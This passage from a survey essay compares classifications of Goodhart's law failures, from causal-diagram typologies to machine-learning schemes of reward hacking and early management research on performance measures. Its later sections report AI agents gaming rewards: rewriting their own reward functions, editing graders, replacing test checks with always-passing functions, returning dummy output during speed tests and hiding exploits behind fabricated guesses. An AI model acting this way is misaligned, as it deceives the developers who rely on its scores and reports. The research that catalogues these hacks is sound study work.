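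Simulations have the same problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an evenly spread goal with log-normal error (error whose logarithm is normally distributed), and the average goal rose, fell, and rose again to a new high. They could not prove that this pattern was real and warned that the calculation might be unreliable. Gui and colleagues' theorem implies that the average goal must eventually return to the overall average in this case, so any second rise could not last.

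### Severity and the four types

Independent noise is regressional by definition, so the songs show that a purely regressional failure can undo all the gain from selection. Garrabrant's claim that this type is the most benign rests on a model with normal noise. With heavy-tailed noise, his claim holds only in the narrower sense that selection can't do worse than a random choice as long as the noise is independent of the goal. The restaurants are harder to classify because, like the lemonade, they fit the verbal definition of regressional Goodhart but not its model of independent noise.

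Extremal failures have no such floor. The wine grower's quality formula gives −15 at 30 degrees above the baseline, compared with 5 at its peak. But an extremal failure can also be temporary. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a change in regime, suppose the goal equals the proxy up to 10 and is 3 lower than the proxy beyond that. The goal drops from 10 to about 7 as the proxy crosses 10, then rises again and passes its old peak once the proxy exceeds 13. A regulator who stopped at the first sign of harm would miss this recovery.

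Some causal failures leave the goal unchanged, and others make it worse. A mechanic who glues down the dashboard needle doesn't change the engine, but a regulator who kills birds to protect crops ends up with more insects. The correlation definition would count an intervention on a shared cause as weak Goodhart even if the intervention raised the goal to its highest level.

Adversarial failures vary just as much in severity. If all borrowers inflate their credit scores by the same amount, a lender can correct for it, but in the cobra story, Delhi ends up with more snakes than it had before the reward.

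## Can the failures be sorted by what the optimizer misunderstood?

A regulator who knew exactly how a proxy's errors were distributed would know when to stop optimizing it. This suggests sorting Goodhart failures by what the regulator got wrong. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), presents such a scheme, devised by Justin Shovelain at the research organisation Convergence Analysis. Unlike Manheim and Garrabrant, Mateusz claims his list is complete. He is right in a sense, but largely because of how he defines a failure.

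### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram shows which variables affect which others. Suppose a farmer decides how much fertilizer to spread on a wheat field, wants a large harvest, and judges its size by counting truckloads. Call the amount of fertilizer I, for intervention. The diagram is

I → G → M

because the fertilizer affects the harvest, and the harvest affects the number of truckloads.

The variables and arrows make up the diagram's *structure*. Each variable also has a *function* that calculates its value from the variables with arrows into it. For the harvest, this might be G = 4 + 2I + U, where G is the harvest in tonnes per hectare and I is the fertilizer in hundreds of kilograms per hectare. U is the *random component*, here the weather. If U averages zero, a hectare given 100 kilograms of fertilizer should yield 6 tonnes on average.

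The farmer acts on I, and M only reflects the result. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator uses M itself to choose among states. This difference makes it hard for Mateusz to fit their types into his scheme.

Shovelain had already used causal diagrams in 2022, to sort proxies by their position relative to the goal:

- A *parent* proxy helps cause the goal. Money contributes to happiness, but someone who keeps chasing it after it has done all it can may lose friends and free time.
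- A *child* proxy is an effect of the goal. A test for common contaminants reflects water quality until the water contains something the test doesn't cover.
- A *sibling* proxy shares a cause with the goal. Skill helps people both to pass an entrance test and to do the job well, but a leaked question paper helps only with the test.
- A *disconnected* proxy has no causal link to the goal. There are fewer pirates than there were 200 years ago and the world is warmer, but more pirates wouldn't cool it.

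Manheim commented that this seemed very close to the diagrams of causal failure in the 2018 paper. Shovelain replied that those diagrams show how an action breaks a relationship, while his show the original relationship. That difference is real, but it also means that a proxy's position in his diagrams doesn't determine how it will fail. An entrance test is a sibling proxy whether it fails because its questions leak or because luck decides among the top candidates. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also classifies relationships, and distinguishes three causal structures, one of which is a hidden common cause. It concludes that a system that learns from such data without taking the structure into account can end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal.

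### Nine kinds of mistake

The 2025 typology classifies the regulator's mistake instead. In a *structural* error, the regulator's causal model has the wrong variables or arrows. Mateusz's example is amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers long suspected that the plaques helped cause the disease and tried to develop drugs against them. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help the patient.

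In a *functional* error, the regulator knows what affects what but not how. For example, doctors used to advise parents to keep small children away from common allergens. Exposure did affect allergies, but in the opposite direction to what doctors expected, because the immune system needs exposure to learn which foods are safe.

The third kind is a *randomness* error, in which the regulator has the wrong distribution for a random component. For instance, people who assume that accident severity has a thin tail will prepare too little for the worst accidents. Some errors of this kind are harmless. A farmer who cares only about the average harvest can misjudge how variable the weather is and still choose the best dose of fertilizer, provided the weather adds or subtracts the same amounts whatever the farmer does. Other errors cause failures even when the average is right. If the drive to the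 station takes 20 minutes on half of all days and 40 minutes on the rest, a commuter who thinks it always takes 30 minutes will miss the train half the time.

Mateusz also distinguishes three ways of making each mistake. The regulator may have learned something false. It may have learned something true that no longer held by the time it mattered, which he calls a transfer failure. Or its own action may have disrupted a relationship that would otherwise have held, which he calls a non-interference failure. Combining these with the three mistakes gives nine cells, which the farmer example could fill as follows.

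| | Learned wrongly | Failed to transfer | Broken by the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Fertilized fields did better only because they had the best soil | The farm now grows soybeans, which can take nitrogen from the air | The fertilizer also feeds weeds, which the farmer's diagram leaves out |
| Function | The farmer assumes that large doses add as much per kilogram as small ones | Drier summers make each kilogram less effective | Years of heavy use make the soil acidic, so each kilogram adds less |
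| Randomness | The farmer judges the risk of storms from five calm years | Storms have become more common | Heavily fertilized wheat grows tall and falls over in storms, so harvests vary more |

The last column overlaps with the first. Mateusz admits that acting on the variables in a causal diagram cannot change the diagram itself. Fertilizer could already feed weeds before the farmer spread any, so the diagram was wrong from the start. The column is still useful because it picks out errors that may not show up in the data until somebody acts.

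A tiny difference can also decide whether an error is structural or functional. Let the harvest be G = 4 + *b*I + U, and suppose the farmer believes that *b* is 2. If *b* is really 0, there is no arrow from fertilizer to harvest, and the error is structural. If *b* is really 0.01, the arrow exists and the error is functional, though the farmer would hardly notice the difference. Mateusz's order of learning suggests that a case can be labeled by its earliest error, since one has to get the structure right before the function and, more or less, the function right before the randomness.

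### Why the list is supposed to be complete

The regulator wants to choose the *i* that maximizes E[*u*(G) | do(I = *i*)], where *u*(G) is how much the regulator values each level of the goal. The structure, the functions and the random distributions together determine this expectation for every *i*. A regulator who chooses anything worse than the best available action must therefore have at least one of these three wrong or have failed at the calculation.

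This argument is valid because a causal diagram has only three ingredients. The scheme therefore covers every Goodhart failure that comes from a causal mistake, but it also covers causal mistakes that have nothing to do with proxies. Mateusz's examples of functional errors include two in which nobody was optimizing anything: the belief that planets move in circles, and the expectation that an animal's metabolic rate rises with the 2/3 power of its mass instead of the 3/4 power.

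A real regulator can never have the whole diagram right either. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) discusses the similar idea that a decision-maker can escape Goodhart's law by assigning probabilities to everything the goal might be. He agrees that this would eliminate every type of failure if the probabilities were objectively correct and covered all the relevant evidence. But a decision-maker is a small part of the world and can't hold a model as complicated as the whole. The truth may not be among the possibilities it considers, and then more evidence may not bring its beliefs any closer to it.

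*AISC team report* (2023), from a project on milder forms of optimization, adds that the best actions usually lie far from the cases where designers have much data about the goal. The decision-maker must then rely on prior assumptions about how reliable the proxy is. So after any failure, an investigator can find something the regulator was wrong about, which makes the claim that every failure contains a mistake hard to refute.

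Failures of calculation fit the nine cells less well. Suppose a chess player knows the rules and has read the opposing program's code, so every move has a known effect and nothing is random. If the player uses captured pieces as a proxy for winning, they may still take a queen and get checkmated ten moves later. They had no false belief about the structure, the functions or the randomness, but they couldn't look far enough ahead. Mateusz counts a wrong ranking of possible interventions as a functional error, and argues that knowledge and calculation blur together because all knowledge comes from inference. That keeps the scheme complete, but only by stretching "mistaken about the function" to include not having worked out its consequences.

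### Can there be a failure without a mistake?

Mateusz says that a Goodhart failure occurs when the change in the goal falls short of expectations and the regulator, on learning this, sees that they should have acted differently. Read literally, this definition includes bad luck. Suppose the farmer knows that hail destroys one crop in ten, correctly judges that fertilizer is worth the money anyway, and loses the crop to hail. In hindsight, the farmer should have saved the money, but they were not mistaken about the odds. As *AISC team report* notes, an action can turn out badly and still be the best the agent could have chosen given what it knew.

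Excluding such cases requires "should have" to mean that a better choice was available given the true odds. But then every failure involves a mistake by definition, and completeness follows without looking at any cases.

Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 definition requires only that the relationship between proxy and goal collapse, so a causal failure can happen without a mistake. For example, the teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skill may foresee that their results on two tests will then correlate less, and decide that the training is worth it. That is a Goodhart effect under the 2018 definition, but for Mateusz it isn't a failure, because the teacher got the expected result and doesn't regret it. The two claims therefore don't contradict each other, but the nine cells are incomplete under the broader definition.

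A harder test comes from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper that studies proxies in a model without uncertainty. In one example, the goal is the sum of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can be negative, and together they must satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone.

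If happiness and beauty both start at 3, their total is 6. At first, happiness can rise without reducing beauty because some of the budget is unused, and the total can reach about 6.6. After that, more happiness reduces beauty. The process ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, a lower total than at the start. If both had started at 2, the same process would have raised the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The general result, which Neth takes from earlier work, is that maximizing such a proxy drives everything the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible value, provided that everything draws on the same limited resources.

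Whether anyone made a mistake depends on whose beliefs count. A machine that maximizes happiness does its task perfectly and may have full information about the model. The people who chose the proxy may also know that beauty matters but have no way to measure it. If they expected the total to keep rising, Mateusz's scheme can classify their error as functional, but the machine has made no error. The scheme therefore has to describe what the *regulator* misunderstood, even if another system does the optimizing.

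Even the regulator may not have misunderstood anything. Neth mentions that people may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimizing after a proxy has begun to fail. For example, an official who must apply a bad formula until parliament repeals it can predict the damage exactly. The legislators may not have been mistaken either, since they might have understood the damage and accepted it for political reasons.

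### Mistakes about the goal

The nine cells also leave out a regulator's mistakes about what they want. The function *u* appears in the calculation, but no row covers getting *u* wrong. Shovelain's 2022 work did include this kind of mistake. For example, a person might pursue money and discover that they really wanted both money and free time, even if they understood perfectly how to get rich.

Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, shows how much can go wrong through uncertainty about the goal alone. Suppose a factory's real goal is the number of nails it makes, and its proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. The AI system running the factory is unsure of the goal, and gives equal weight to the number of nails and to twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. The average of these two goals is the number of pieces. If the factory makes 1,000 pieces, of which 10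 are nails, the goals have values of 10 and 1,990, which average 1,000. The system will therefore maximize the proxy as if it were certain that the proxy was right.

Nobody would want the mirror-image goal, and Armstrong argues that knowing this is enough to break the symmetry. The system doesn't need to learn anything new about metal, machines or nails. One could repair the typology by adding a fourth row for mistakes about the goal.

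In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last part of a series begun in 2021, Charlie Steiner argues that people have no single set of true values for an AI system to discover. A fourth row wouldn't solve this problem. For example, one can describe a reluctant addict as wanting heroin or as not wanting it, and both descriptions fit the same facts about what the addict does. On this view, optimizing hard for one reasonable interpretation of what people want will often be bad according to another.

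Steiner identifies bad behaviours that don't depend on true values. An AI system might model people in a way they would object to, or resolve conflicts between different readings of their wishes in a way they dislike. It might also push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Two observers with the same complete causal diagram could disagree about whether such a system had failed, because the diagram doesn't determine which reading of the goal to use. The typology works well for cases where people were plainly wrong about what optimizing the proxy would produce, and Steiner says most familiar examples of Goodhart's law are of this kind.

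### Agents who respond

Mateusz treats adversarial Goodhart as a case where the environment has changed between learning and acting, which would put it in the column for transfer failures. This fits some cases, such as a publisher whose staff start borrowing books after the library has learned that loans reflect enjoyment. But if the publisher did this *because* the library had begun to use loan counts, the library's own action changed the relationship between loans and enjoyment, and the case belongs in the next column. Mateusz also mentions, under randomness, a regulator who mistakes an adversary's deliberate moves for noise. The adversarial type therefore has no cell of its own, which makes sense if "adversarial" describes who acts rather than what the optimizer misunderstood.

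Opponents who can predict the regulator's choice are harder to handle. Demski suggests that dealing with adversaries seems to require some randomness in one's own choices. Suppose a customs officer can watch only one of two gates each day, and watches the north gate with probability *p*. A smuggler who knows *p*, but not the day's choice, uses whichever gate the officer watches less often. The officer then catches the smuggler with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is zero if the officer always watches the same gate and one half if the officer tosses a coin each day.

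Mateusz's main analysis covers only interventions that set a variable to a fixed value, and here every fixed value fails. He allows in a footnote that a regulator might set a distribution instead. If the intervention is *p*, the diagram works again, as long as it includes the smuggler's reaction to *p*. The typology can cover agents who respond to a rule, but the regulator has to model someone who is modelling the regulator. It fits overfishing less well, because every boat owner may understand the whole diagram and still have reason to take too many fish.

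### Fitting the four types into the scheme

Mateusz calls extremal Goodhart a special case of functional error. That fits the example of the wine grower, who left a squared term out of the formula for quality. It fits the example of Robert Wadlow less well, because a scout who expected him to be a superb basketball player would be missing a variable, the disorder that caused his height, which is a structural error.

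Causal Goodhart becomes a failure to understand the structure, as when what the regulator changes has no effect on the goal. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, takes a similar view and tests it on AI systems that learn by trial and error. In a simple example, a method that can learn from actions chosen under a different policy relied on a correlation with no reliable causal effect behind it, while a method that learns only from the results of its own current policy did not. This fits the typology, which assumes for simplicity that regulators learn by observing rather than experimenting.

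However, the type of mistake doesn't determine the type of failure. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* points out that structural mistakes can also lead to regressional or extremal failures. For example, when a regulator overlooks an intermediate step and then only selects, Mateusz would call the mistake structural, and Manheim would call the failure regressional.

Regressional Goodhart is the hardest to place. Mateusz says that it occurs when the intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the goal, which adds an arrow from I to M in the diagram. He argues that Garrabrant's "noise" can't be a random component, because nothing in a causal diagram affects random components. But selection doesn't need to affect the noise. For example, four job applicants might each have an ability of 0 or 1 and luck of 0 or 1, with every combination occurring once. The test score is ability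 plus luck, and the employer hires the applicant who scores 2. That applicant has luck of 1, above the average of 0.5, even though the employer changed nobody's luck.

The extra arrow can be justified if I stands for *which applicant to hire*. Choosing a different applicant changes both the ability and the luck of the person hired, so I affects that person's score by both routes. But an arrow from I to M also describes an employer who writes in a higher score by hand, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation and class as causal, so the diagram no longer distinguishes a lucky applicant from a forged score.

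The employer's disappointment may not count as a failure under Mateusz's definition. An employer who takes the score at face value expects an ability of 2 and gets 1, but would still hire the same person after learning about luck. Manheim makes the related point, in a comment on *All I know is Goodhart*, that regressional Goodhart occurs whether or not one knows the true value function. The official who compared precise and noisy health trials, however, would have chosen different treatments after correcting for the noise. The official's mistake was about how much the measurements vary, so it belongs in the randomness row, although Mateusz's mapping suggests that it belongs with the arrows.

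## How do machine-learning classifications of reward hacking compare with the four types?

Machine-learning researchers mostly classify *reward hacking* by what an AI system does or what it exploits. Reward hacking means the system scores well on its reward without doing what its designers wanted. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error to repeat actions that earn a numerical reward. The reward is the proxy, and the designers are the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant instead classify failures by how the link between proxy and goal breaks, so the categories in most machine-learning schemes don't correspond one to one with the four types. One 2019 scheme tries to match its categories to the types directly.

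### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists Goodhart's law as one of several sources of reward hacking, using the term for cases where a measure correlates with success until a system optimizes it strongly. Another source is a goal that the system can observe only in part. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. On the broad definition, this is also a Goodhart failure, specifically a causal one, because the robot raises the proxy without cleaning anything.

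Later researchers divided reward hacking into gaming and tampering. In *specification gaming*, a system earns reward in a way that the scoring rules allow but the designers did not intend. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when tampering would serve a system's goals, and distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The cleaning robot could rewrite the code that counts messes, or hold a picture of a clean room in front of its camera. Both are causal failures because they change the measured reward without cleaning the room.

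In the standard example of gaming, an AI system playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting blocks along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy. In the boat race, the designers could have rewarded only finishing, or stopped the blocks from reappearing. Either change would have prevented the circling, so it is hard to say whether the reward or the environment was at fault.

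Gaming can also lead to tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions in a new environment, although nobody had trained them to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but retraining the models not to game their rewards did not eliminate it.

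Pan and colleagues (2022) classified flaws in the reward instead of the system's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives their three types as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Traffic control can illustrate all three:

- In a *misweighting* error, the reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong importance. A city that wants quick and safe journeys might count accidents too little.
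- In an *ontological* error, the reward uses a different quantity to represent the same idea. The city might measure the average speed of cars instead of how long journeys take.
- In a *scope* error, the reward covers only part of what matters. The city might measure journeys on main roads and ignore side streets.

Suppose ten cars could all drive at 80 km/h, but nine could drive at 100 km/h if the tenth never joined the motorway. Keeping the tenth car waiting would raise the average speed of all ten from 80 to 90 km/h, so a system that maximized average speed would make it wait forever, and its driver would never arrive.

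These types describe the proxy before anyone optimizes it, so they don't determine how it will fail. For example, the same scope error can lead to different failures if the figures cover only main roads. A family that uses them to choose where to live may end up in a city with slow side streets, which is a regressional failure if speeds on side streets vary independently of speeds on main roads. If a traffic engineer improves the figures by diverting cars into side streets, the failure is causal.

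### From the ideal to the revealed specification

Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, made the most direct comparison with the four types. They began with an existing scheme with three versions of a system's objective. The *ideal specification* perfectly describes what the designers want, the *design specification* is the objective they state, and the *revealed specification* is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

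They added two more versions, which gives a chain of five:

ideal → model → design → implementation → revealed

The *model specification* is the best proxy available in the chosen mathematical form, such as the best reward function that uses only the information the system records. The *implementation specification* is the code that runs, including the environment's code. An error can enter at any of the four gaps.

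| Gap | What goes wrong | Type of Goodhart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | Even the best proxy of the chosen form misses part of the goal | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designers write a reward that invites gaming or side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The code lets the system tamper with its reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The system does not behave as the code intends, for example by exploring unsafely | None directly, since this is a robustness problem |

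Krakovna and Kumar place the boat race in the gap between model and design, and call it an extremal failure due to a change in regime. Following the course is a *local maximum* of the reward, which means that small changes to the boat's path lower the score. Suppose the course has 20 blocks worth 10 points each and takes two minutes to finish. A boat that follows it gets 200 points, and loses 10 for every block it misses. But if three of the blocks reappear every ten seconds, a boat that circles them gets 30 points each time, or 360 in two minutes. The designers had a path along the course in mind, and the score stopped tracking progress once the boat left that path.

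Both parts of that label are uncertain. If progress is the number of different blocks the boat hits and the score is the total number of hits, then the score equals progress plus the number of repeat hits. This formula holds for paths with and without repeats, and the two quantities are equal until the boat hits a block twice. The designers could have known the formula but ignored repeats, in which case the failure looks more like model insufficiency.

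The boat race also fits Krakovna and Kumar's own description of a causal failure, in which an agent intervenes to maximize the proxy without affecting the goal, as the agent does here by steering in circles. The failure can also be called extremal because training chooses among complete ways of steering the boat, some of which are very unlike what the designers imagined. As with the library that picks a loan policy, the classification depends on whether choosing a plan counts as selection.

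Their other extremal example is a side effect. A robot earns full reward for carrying a box across a room, whether or not it breaks a vase. If three of its four equally quick routes go through the vase and it picks a route at random, it breaks the vase three times out of four. Optimizing harder does not help, because all four routes already earn the maximum reward.

Krakovna and Kumar attribute this to model insufficiency, since the reward omits something that matters, so many more options are best under the reward than under the goal. But if routes that break the vase earn the same reward as routes that don't, the vase's fate is left to chance, just as a scout who selects on height leaves coordination to chance. That resembles a regressional failure. If breaking the vase made the trip quicker, the reward would favor breaking it, as in Neth's example where maximizing happiness uses up beauty.

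Tampering is a clearer match for the causal type. In a game called Rocks & Diamonds, a system should deliver diamonds to a goal area, but it can also change its reward function to pay for rocks. The causal diagram is

G → M ← X

where G is the number of diamonds delivered, M is the reward, and X is the setting of the reward function. Changing X raises M and leaves G alone. X can also be the human feedback the system learns from, what it observes, or the state of its shutdown button. Demski and Garrabrant were less sure how to classify such cases.

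### Where the chain does not fit

Krakovna and Kumar doubt that the model specification separates regressional from extremal failures, because a poor choice of mathematical form can cause systematic errors. In the earlier wine example, the formula for quality has a squared term. Suppose the grower can use only a straight line, but has perfect data on sites spread evenly from 0 to 19 degrees above 15 °C. The closest line to these data rises by 0.05 per degree, so the grower picks the hottest site, where the wine has a quality of 0.95, compared with 5 at the best site.

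No other line fits better, so the whole error lies between the ideal and the model specification. It therefore counts as regressional under the chain. But the error comes from leaving out a squared term, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, a form of extremal failure.

Krakovna and Kumar conclude that adversarial failures could occur anywhere from the ideal to the implementation specification, rather than in one particular gap, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the goal.

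Looking inside the trained system can reveal Goodhart failures in the last gap too. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself pursues an objective, which may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Krakovna and Kumar match four ways the objectives can differ with the four types. For example, the failure is regressional if the model's objective is only approximately right, and adversarial if the model behaves well in training to protect a different objective. So the same system can have a robustness problem from the designers' point of view and a Goodhart failure when analyzed in terms of its internal objective.

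### Sorting by what the system exploits

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, arrange reward hacking in four levels:

- *Feature-level* hacks exploit surface features that tend to go with high scores, such as length or politeness.
- *Representation-level* hacks skip the real work, for example by making up reasoning to support a guessed answer.
- *Evaluator-level* hacks exploit the blind spots of the model or person that gives the score.
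- *Environment-level* hacks change the tests, records or tools on which the score depends.

They attribute this to designers compressing many human criteria into one score. Very different behaviours can then receive the same score, as when a grader cannot tell a valid proof from a fabricated one. The broken vase is an example of the same problem, since the robot received equal reward whether or not it broke the vase. Training pushes the model towards the easiest high-scoring behaviour, and fabricating a proof may be easier than finding a valid one.

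The survey's levels group failures differently from the four types. Padding an answer and rewriting a test are both causal failures, but padding is at the bottom of the survey's scale and rewriting a test is at the top. Choosing the longest of a model's ordinary answers and training the model to pad are both feature-level failures, but the first is regressional and the second is causal.

Some behaviours span more than one level. Wang and colleagues class sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs, as a feature-level hack. They class a deeper form, in which the model builds arguments for the user's view and suppresses evidence against it, as representation-level.

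*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) sorts hacks by which of the evaluator's protections failed. Its four examples come from an experiment in which AI agents searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Akhbari cites the four types but does not assign them to the examples, so the last column below gives one possible assignment.

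| What the agents did | Protection that failed | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a method many times with different random seeds and reported the best result | Control of random variation | Regressional |
| Submitted both possible labels for a test item and compared the scores | Preventing scores from revealing answers | Causal |
| Ran the tests directly to get the answers | Isolation from the tests | Causal |
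| Found shortcuts in the data, such as always giving the most frequent answer | Checks for contaminated data | Extremal, if the shortcut fails on other data |

Reporting the best seed can make a useless method look good, just as the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The agent does this deliberately, so the failure may also be adversarial. Akhbari sets that question aside by treating reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not the agents. This makes his scheme easier to apply, since nobody has to work out what an agent intended.

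However, he measures the gap between score and true quality as an absolute difference, which hides whether the score is too high or too low. An evaluator that marks every solution 10 points too low has an average gap of 10 but still picks the best solution. An evaluator that marks only one bad solution 10 points too high has a much smaller average gap, but may well pick that solution.

### Sorting by what the system does

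Lists of behaviour are more detailed. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 patterns in five groups: imitation of authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy, off-topic answers, and style without substance. For the patterns in law and compliance, two attorneys prepared good answers using examples from a language model. Another model then rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. The researchers tested whether eight reward models scored the good answer higher.

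One reward model preferred the good answer in almost 99% of pairs for one kind of sycophantic flaw, but in only 21% for another, the removal of appropriate caveats. A classification by mechanism would not reveal this difference. But the pairs alone do not show Goodhart failures, because they involved no optimization. The type of failure depends on whether an answer without caveats wins because a user picks the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers or because training has taught the model writing the answers to drop caveats.

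*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven datasets into six categories: output style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. It classes changing a test as evaluation gaming, patching the program that runs the tests as environment exploitation, and replacing the checking function with one that always passes as reward tampering. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, all three are interventions that bypass the goal. The separate categories are still useful to someone who has to protect the tests and wants to know which file the agent changed.

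The deception category covers agents that hide their exploits, a distinction missing from the four types. In one example, an agent playing a word game reads the answer from a file and then makes up plausible guesses. Reading the file is enough to spoil the score, and the fake guesses hide how the agent found the answer. The adversarial type is the closest match, but it also covers agents that exploit a measure openly.

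*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of hack by AI agents that do machine-learning research. It separates hacks that work on many tasks from hacks that depend on how a particular task is measured. In one task-specific hack, an agent that had to make a language model run faster returned dummy output during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. In another, an agent edited the grader to keep the best of several runs instead of the average. This hack is both causal and regressional, because editing the grader is an intervention and taking the best run selects for luck.

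In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) sort reward hacking by systems that play games or control simulated robots into six categories. They put the boat race under specification gaming, which they separate from proxy optimization, where the proxy correlates poorly with the goal. Their software detects specification gaming when the ratio of proxy to goal changes from its usual value, and proxy optimization when the correlation between them falls. These two tests are close to the two readings of "statistical relationship" in the first section, the prediction rule and the correlation. One failure can damage both the rule and the correlation, so the categories overlap. Wireheading and reward tampering also overlap, because the examples of both include direct changes to the reward.

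*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates attempting a shortcut from succeeding. The researchers collected 173,561 attempts by a small language model to solve programming problems, using prompts that encouraged shortcuts. Some agents deleted a test but still failed another. The proxy did not rise, so there was no Goodhart failure, but designers still want to detect such attempts. In 150 other cases, a program took a shortcut but also passed the hidden tests. Nearly all of these programs contained special answers for the visible tests as well as a method that worked in general. Proxy and goal agreed in these cases, so again none of the four types applies.

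Many of these lists come from programming, where a test file is an obvious target for the agent. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that every model they tested gamed its instructions in most of eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. A list made for code may therefore need new categories to cover other tasks.

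### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Sorts by | Separates what the four types merge | Merges what the four types separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming and tampering | Whether the system changes the reward process | Padding an answer and editing the grader | Different mechanisms behind gaming |
| Pan and colleagues | Flaw in the reward | Wrong weights and missing areas | Selection and intervention |
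| Krakovna and Kumar | Stage at which the error enters | Errors in the stated objective and errors in the code | Noise and systematic error, when both come from the mathematical form |
| Wang and colleagues | What the system exploits | Surface features and the testing environment | Choosing long answers and padding answers |
| Akhbari | Protection that failed | Answers leaked by scores and answers leaked by tests | Accidental and deliberate exploitation |
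| Liu and colleagues | Flaw in the answer | Flattery and false authority | Selection and intervention |
| Quan and colleagues | Behaviour and its target | Changing a test and changing the program that runs it | Choosing and producing answers with a misleading style |
| Li and colleagues | Action, and how widely it works | Fabricated results and an altered grader | Luck and intervention within one hack |
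| Shihab and colleagues | Behaviour, detected by its symptoms | A changed ratio and a lower correlation | Different mechanisms with the same symptom |
| Jiang and colleagues | Behaviour, and whether it succeeded | Failed and successful attempts | Different mechanisms behind a shortcut |

The machine-learning schemes omit the distinction between selection and intervention more often than any other. Most of their examples involve a system that has already learned or carried out the bad behaviour, so the distinction seldom comes up. It matters more when developers can choose between picking an existing model's highest-scoring answer and training the model on that score.

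### Do annotators agree on the categories?

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divides programming hacks into 54 kinds in ten groups. Three software engineers independently reviewed its examples. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 on the kind of hack and 0.78 on whether there was a hack. About 39% of the examples contained more than one kind. However, an AI model had produced the examples from the same list of kinds, so they probably fit the list better than naturally occurring hacks would.

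Jiang and colleagues had people use a language model to help check the labels of 305 runs. The checks matched the labels in 97% of runs (kappa 0.94). Shihab and colleagues report a kappa of 0.847 among three experts who labelled 2,156 episodes, but this single figure doesn't show which of the six categories the experts disagreed on.

AI judges can also agree well on whether a hack occurred. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges gave the same answer in 93.6% of 1,258 runs, for a kappa of 0.87. They agree less about how serious the behaviour is. *Incident-Arena* (2026) had four AI models label 2,272 runs as honest, suspicious or exploitative, and kappa for pairs of judges ranged from 0.12 to 0.67. One judge flagged 15% of the runs and another flagged 68%. Two of the judges gave the same label in only 51% of runs, but their rankings of the runs by suspicion had a correlation of 0.85, so they seem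 to have disagreed mainly about how suspicious a run had to be for each label.

People who largely agree on how to classify behaviour may still disagree about the mechanism behind it. Two people can watch the boat go round in circles and both call it specification gaming, but to agree on whether the failure is extremal or causal, they would also have to agree on whether the system selected a way of steering or intervened on the score.

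## How do management and public administration classify the failures of performance measures?

Management researchers were classifying the failures of performance measures long before anyone wrote about reward hacking. V. F. Ridgway published an article on the subject in 1956, almost twenty years before Goodhart's remark about monetary policy. Later researchers in the field sorted failures mainly by behaviour, as most machine-learning researchers do today. The field's examples come from employment offices, hospitals, schools and police forces.

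### Ridgway on single, multiple and composite measures

Ridgway grouped his cases by how many measures an organization used, according to a summary of the article by Martin, an accounting professor. One public employment agency used a *single* measure, the number of interviews each interviewer held. The interviewers rushed, and few applicants found jobs. A law enforcement agency expected its investigators to handle eight cases a month. Late in the month, they picked quick, easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting.

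One response is to use *multiple* measures. The management writer Peter Drucker had recommended eight for a business, including innovation, profitability and public responsibility. Ridgway objected that employees then have to judge for themselves whether an improvement on one measure is worth a decline on another.

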